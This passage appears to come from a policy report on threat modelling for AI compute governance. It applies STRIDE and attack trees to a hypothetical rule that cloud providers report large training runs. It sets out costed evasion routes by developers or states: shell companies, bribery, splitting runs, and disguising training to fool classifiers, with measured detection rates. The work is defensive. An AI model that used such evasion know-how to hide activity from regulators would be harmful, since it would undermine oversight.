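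The independence of the six verification methods is doubtful when the attacker is a state. A government that used a small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at the same time. A shared weakness might also affect all three technical methods. If the six methods behaved like two independent ones, the combined chance of detection would be 64%. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, which would be a lot of people to keep quiet. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reduce the staff a project needs.

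Even with state-proof hardware, inspectors would still need those weaker checks to find older chips and secret factories. The hardware may also arrive too late. Governments can require such features because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in the pessimistic case. Mechanisms that take six to eight years from 2026 would arrive between 2032 and 2034.

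Verification against a state that would cheat in secret should not wait for perfect hardware. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and site visits need little new technology, and even a moderate chance of discovery can deter a government with much to lose. If a state might openly leave the agreement, these methods provide only a warning. Until stronger hardware exists, the surest way to lengthen that warning is to limit how many chips the state has when it leaves.

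## Stating the threat model in a proposal

Studies of treaty verification reach different verdicts partly because they assume different attackers. Their readers could compare them more easily if every proposal described its attacker in the same way. Security engineers have a routine for this, which usually has five steps:

1. List what needs protecting and everyone who can affect it.
2. Draw what passes between these parties, such as data, money and equipment.
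3. Ask what could go wrong at each point.
4. Work out how an attacker could combine these failures to reach a goal.
5. Write down what the design assumes and which attackers it leaves out.

The parties are normally people or organisations, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) also treats the AI model as a possible adversary.

A hypothetical law requires every cloud provider to recognise when a customer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and to report it within 30 days. The law is meant to keep the regulator informed about large training runs, but it also has to protect customers' trade secrets. The provider receives the customer's name, payments and software, and its own chips produce readings of power and memory use. The regulator sees only the provider's reports, so it depends on the provider for everything else.

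### What can go wrong

The best-known checklist for the third step is STRIDE, in which each letter stands for a type of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that they published it in an internal Microsoft journal, which outsiders could not read for over a decade.

| Threat | Meaning | Example under the cloud rule |
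|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | One developer rents chips as a dozen unrelated companies |
| Tampering | Changing data or equipment without permission | A provider's employee edits the stored chip readings |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A developer denies that two jobs trained the same model |
| Information disclosure | Letting secrets reach the wrong people | A leaked report tells rivals about an unreleased model |
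| Denial of service | Stopping a system from working | The monitoring software crashes whenever a certain job runs |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A customer breaks out of its rented machine and turns off the monitoring |

STRIDE works well for finding breaches of a system's rules, but it can miss evasion that breaks none of them. For example, a developer might rent compute from a dozen providers under its own name and stay below 10²⁵ operations at each, which may be legal if the law counts each provider separately.

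### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, so it can also include legal evasion. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who popularised the method, argues in *Attack Trees* (1999) that "security" means little until someone asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

For example, in an attack tree for a safe, the root is the goal of opening it. The branches below are alternative ways to do that, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. The root is an OR node because any one branch is enough. Other nodes are AND nodes, where every step has to succeed. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, a thief must listen to the owner and get the owner to say the numbers.

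Engineers then estimate the cost of each step. An AND node costs as much as all its steps together, while an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay until the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, the cost of using threats instead.

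The costs also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that cost estimates often assume the attacker must hire help, and that time may be a better measure for an attacker who already has the skills. This applies to AI developers, whose own engineers could do much of the work.

Schneier recommends giving the attack tree to someone else, who may think of attacks that its author missed, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Engineers can use attack trees with STRIDE. Shostack's chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) presents them as a way to find threats or to organise those found by other means.

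### From threat to mechanism

Lennart Heim, who researches how governments can use computing power to govern AI, approaches chips by starting with the threat, then asking what assurance would be enough against it, and only then choosing a mechanism.

The order matters because the assurance officials need about a chip can depend on the threat. If the threat is a smuggler, officials may only need to learn within 60 days that a chip has left an approved country, and a timed location check could show that. If the threat is a government that might seize the chips, officials need assurance that the chips will stop working, which a location check can't provide. Someone who starts with the location check may judge it useful or useless without noticing that the assumed threat has changed.

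The required assurance also affects how much inconvenience is reasonable. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that guarantees built into accelerators should add no more than 1–2% to costs in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require them, and 20% if they have high-level support.

Under the cloud rule, the threat is a developer that trains a large model on rented chips without telling the regulator. The regulator needs to be confident that cloud providers would notice and report the training. Possible mechanisms are identity checks, billing records and software that recognises training.

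### Can a provider recognise training?

Workload classification uses outside signs, such as a chip's power use, to infer what kind of job the chip is running without reading the customer's data. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but in cooperative settings, where nobody was trying to fool them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed resistance to deliberate evasion as unsolved, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such resistance.

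Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them, which produced 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on a disguise it had not seen, they trained it without one family and then tested it on that family.

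| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All jobs, disguised and undisguised | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Unfamiliar disguises, on average | 92.2% classified correctly |
| Unfamiliar disguises spread over several chips | At least 99.6% detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises by an evader who had studied the previous classifier | 43–87% detected |

These results are much more informative than the 95% figure, though the largest experiments used eight chips and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari argue that scale helps the defender, because chips that train a model together exchange data in recognisable patterns. They also argue that energy use helps, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it, and so about three times the energy. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the monitor doesn't know how much text the chip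 is processing, and high energy use could also come from a chatbot handling many requests.

The study considers two evaders. A cloud tenant controls only its own software, so the provider can trust the readings from its chips. A hardware operator controls the whole machine and could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to the second case only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering the readings, replacing them on the way to the regulator or swapping the monitoring software for a fake. They leave these guarantees to hardware engineers.

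In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to avoid false readings by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recording the current for five seconds at a time. From these recordings, a classifier separated training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An operator can't forge the probe's readings in software, but a regulator would need physical access to the machines and probably a constant presence on site.

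Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each against a classifier that had seen the other three but not that one. Three were detected at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%, but that figure doesn't show how well the detector would do against a new disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp say the study is not a comprehensive test of evasion.

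The study's most useful result for an attack tree is the cost of the disguises, which reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

### The tree for the cloud rule

Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁶ operations, ten times the reporting limit, without a correct report reaching the regulator. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour without any evasion. The table lists the alternative branches of the attack and what each would add to that cost. For a branch to work, every step in it has to succeed.

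| Branch | Steps | Extra cost | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the customer | Set up a dozen shell companies, keep their payments separate and link their chips unnoticed | $1 million (a guess) | Motivated company |
| Corrupt the records | Bribe the provider's staff and keep them quiet | $5 million (a guess) | Company willing to commit serious crimes |
| Split the run | Find more than ten providers and combine the work | $28 million, if splitting requires a fifth more computing | Company with unusually skilled engineers |
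| Disguise the training | Fool the classifier and explain the large bill | $54–314 million, from the measured slowdowns | Company with skilled engineers and time |
| Control the provider | Own the provider, or order it to stay silent | Little money, but a risk of whistleblowers | Cloud company that trains its own models, or a state |

We estimate the cost of a disguised run by dividing the price of an honest run by the fraction of normal speed that remains. A run at 31% of normal speed needs about 3.3 times as many chip-hours. These estimates are rough because Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown on one chip while adapting existing models of up to 21 billion parameters.

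Disguising the training is the most expensive branch for an ordinary customer. Raising the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 99% would therefore do little to stop a customer who could set up a dozen shell companies for $1 million instead. Schneier found the same with email encryption, where people worried about key length even though an attacker could more easily record what the user typed. The classifier is still necessary, because without one a developer could call its training something else at no cost.

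Identity checks would make the shell companies harder to use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. If this worked, bribery would become the cheapest branch, at $5 million. If the records were also protected, for example by requiring two employees to approve any change, the cheapest branch might become splitting the run, at $28 million.

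A developer that refuses to break the law might start by splitting its training run across several cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also expects that an evader would need more than ten providers, and calls finding that many with enough capacity "a formidable challenge". Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to identify customers who buy from several of them. This would help only if each provider could recognise training on its own chips, so the classifier matters here as well.

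### Rewriting "feasible"

After this exercise, "it is feasible for cloud providers to report large training runs" could become:

*For one year, cloud providers can probably recognise and report training above 10²⁵ operations by customers who would evade the rule for profit but fear prosecution, if providers verify and share customers' identities and inspectors check their records without warning every three months; this excludes developers that train on their own chips, providers that falsify records, and governments that help to hide a run.*

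The sentence is clumsy, but a critic can now challenge each part. The claim is limited to one year because developers will change their training methods and evaders will invent new disguises. Inspections are necessary because the provider keeps the records. "Probably" reflects the lack of tests on large clusters.

The verdict would be stronger for a careless developer that forgets to mention a run, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified all the new, undisguised jobs it was tested on when they ran on familiar kinds of chip. For a cloud company that secretly trains its own model, the verdict would be that nobody has shown the rule to work. This gap is serious because some of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models. A regulator could close part of it with external probes, but the rule would then require inspectors inside the data centres.

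### What company security doesn't prepare a regulator for

These methods come from companies that can read their own logs and install fixes quickly. When the owner is the attacker, they may also own the logs, and installing a fix may require their cooperation.

The regulator also has less information for drawing the diagram in the second step. It may not know how a data centre connects its machines or which employees can edit the records, so some of the arrows will be guesses, and the regulator should label them as guesses. A company can learn from break-ins because it eventually finds many of them, but a regulator that receives no reports of illegal training can't tell whether everyone obeyed the rule or some developers broke it undetected.

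False alarms also do much more harm in AI governance than in corporate security. When a bank's security software wrongly blocks an employee, someone apologises and restores the account. A regulator that wrongly accuses a company of secret training may face a lawsuit, and a false accusation between governments could end an agreement.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. Suppose a regulator applied it once to 1,000 large customers that were not training models and ten that were. It would flag all ten that were training and about 31 that were not, so roughly three in four flagged customers would be innocent. Repeating the test would remove random errors, but it would still flag an unusual scientific program that always resembles training.

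The regulator can make the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider would, since the provider doesn't want to upset its customers. A proposal should therefore specify who sets the sensitivity and also what happens after an alarm, because asking the customer for an explanation is a much smaller step than announcing a violation.

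### Objections to naming the attacker

Vague descriptions of the attacker make it easier for opponents to dismiss any measure that a nation-state could defeat. O'Gara and colleagues call for protection against "well-resourced actors, potentially up to and including state-level actors", which a reader could easily take to mean that every mechanism must stop a state. The verdict on the cloud rule explicitly excludes states, so showing that a state could evade the rule doesn't refute the verdict. Naming states may still encourage worst-case thinking, because opponents may quote the exclusion without the rest of the sentence, and careful wording can't prevent that.

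A published threat model might also help evaders, and some evidence supports this concern. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, evaders who could examine the previous classifier avoided detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining the classifier on those disguises restored detection to 100%, but the retrained classifier caught only 43–87% of unfamiliar disguises of the same type. Even so, Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, because they expect the attacks to improve it.

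The evidence supports keeping the current classifier secret, but not the whole threat model. A regulator can publish its assumed attacker, inspections and exclusions while regularly changing the classifier's settings. An evader would learn little from the exclusions that it couldn't work out itself. For example, a company that can spend $139 million on training already knows that some countries have no reporting rule. AI developers also publish which thieves their security is not meant to stop.

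Attackers change after a rule takes effect, so any threat model will go out of date. Schneier acknowledges that the values in an attack tree change as attacks become easier. A provider can manage this for a classifier by retraining and replacing it. The problem is more serious for mechanisms built into silicon, because designers have to anticipate attackers for as long as the chips stay in use. The proposal could require a review every year, and an earlier one if somebody demonstrates a much cheaper attack or splits a much larger run.

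The most serious objection is that precise labels can make guesses look like measurements. Two of the costs in the table are guesses, but a reader who saw only "$5 million" might assume somebody had measured it. Experts have been badly wrong about such prices before, including the price of equipment for reading a server's memory.

One remedy is to say where each number came from and test whether the conclusion still holds if the number is wrong. If the shell companies cost $10 million instead of $1 million, bribery becomes the cheapest branch at $5 million. If both guesses are ten times too low, the shell companies are still the cheapest branch at $10 million. In either case, improving the classifier is still the wrong priority. That changes only if shell companies, bribery and splitting all cost more than the cheapest disguise, which costs $54 million. The advice to check identities and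 records before refining the classifier is therefore fairly robust, even though the individual prices are uncertain.

Some guesses can't be tested this way because nobody knows even roughly how large the number is. One example is the chance that a government would secretly order a provider to stay silent. A proposal should describe that chance as unknown instead of assigning it a percentage, and should state which part of the verdict would fail if the government gave the order.
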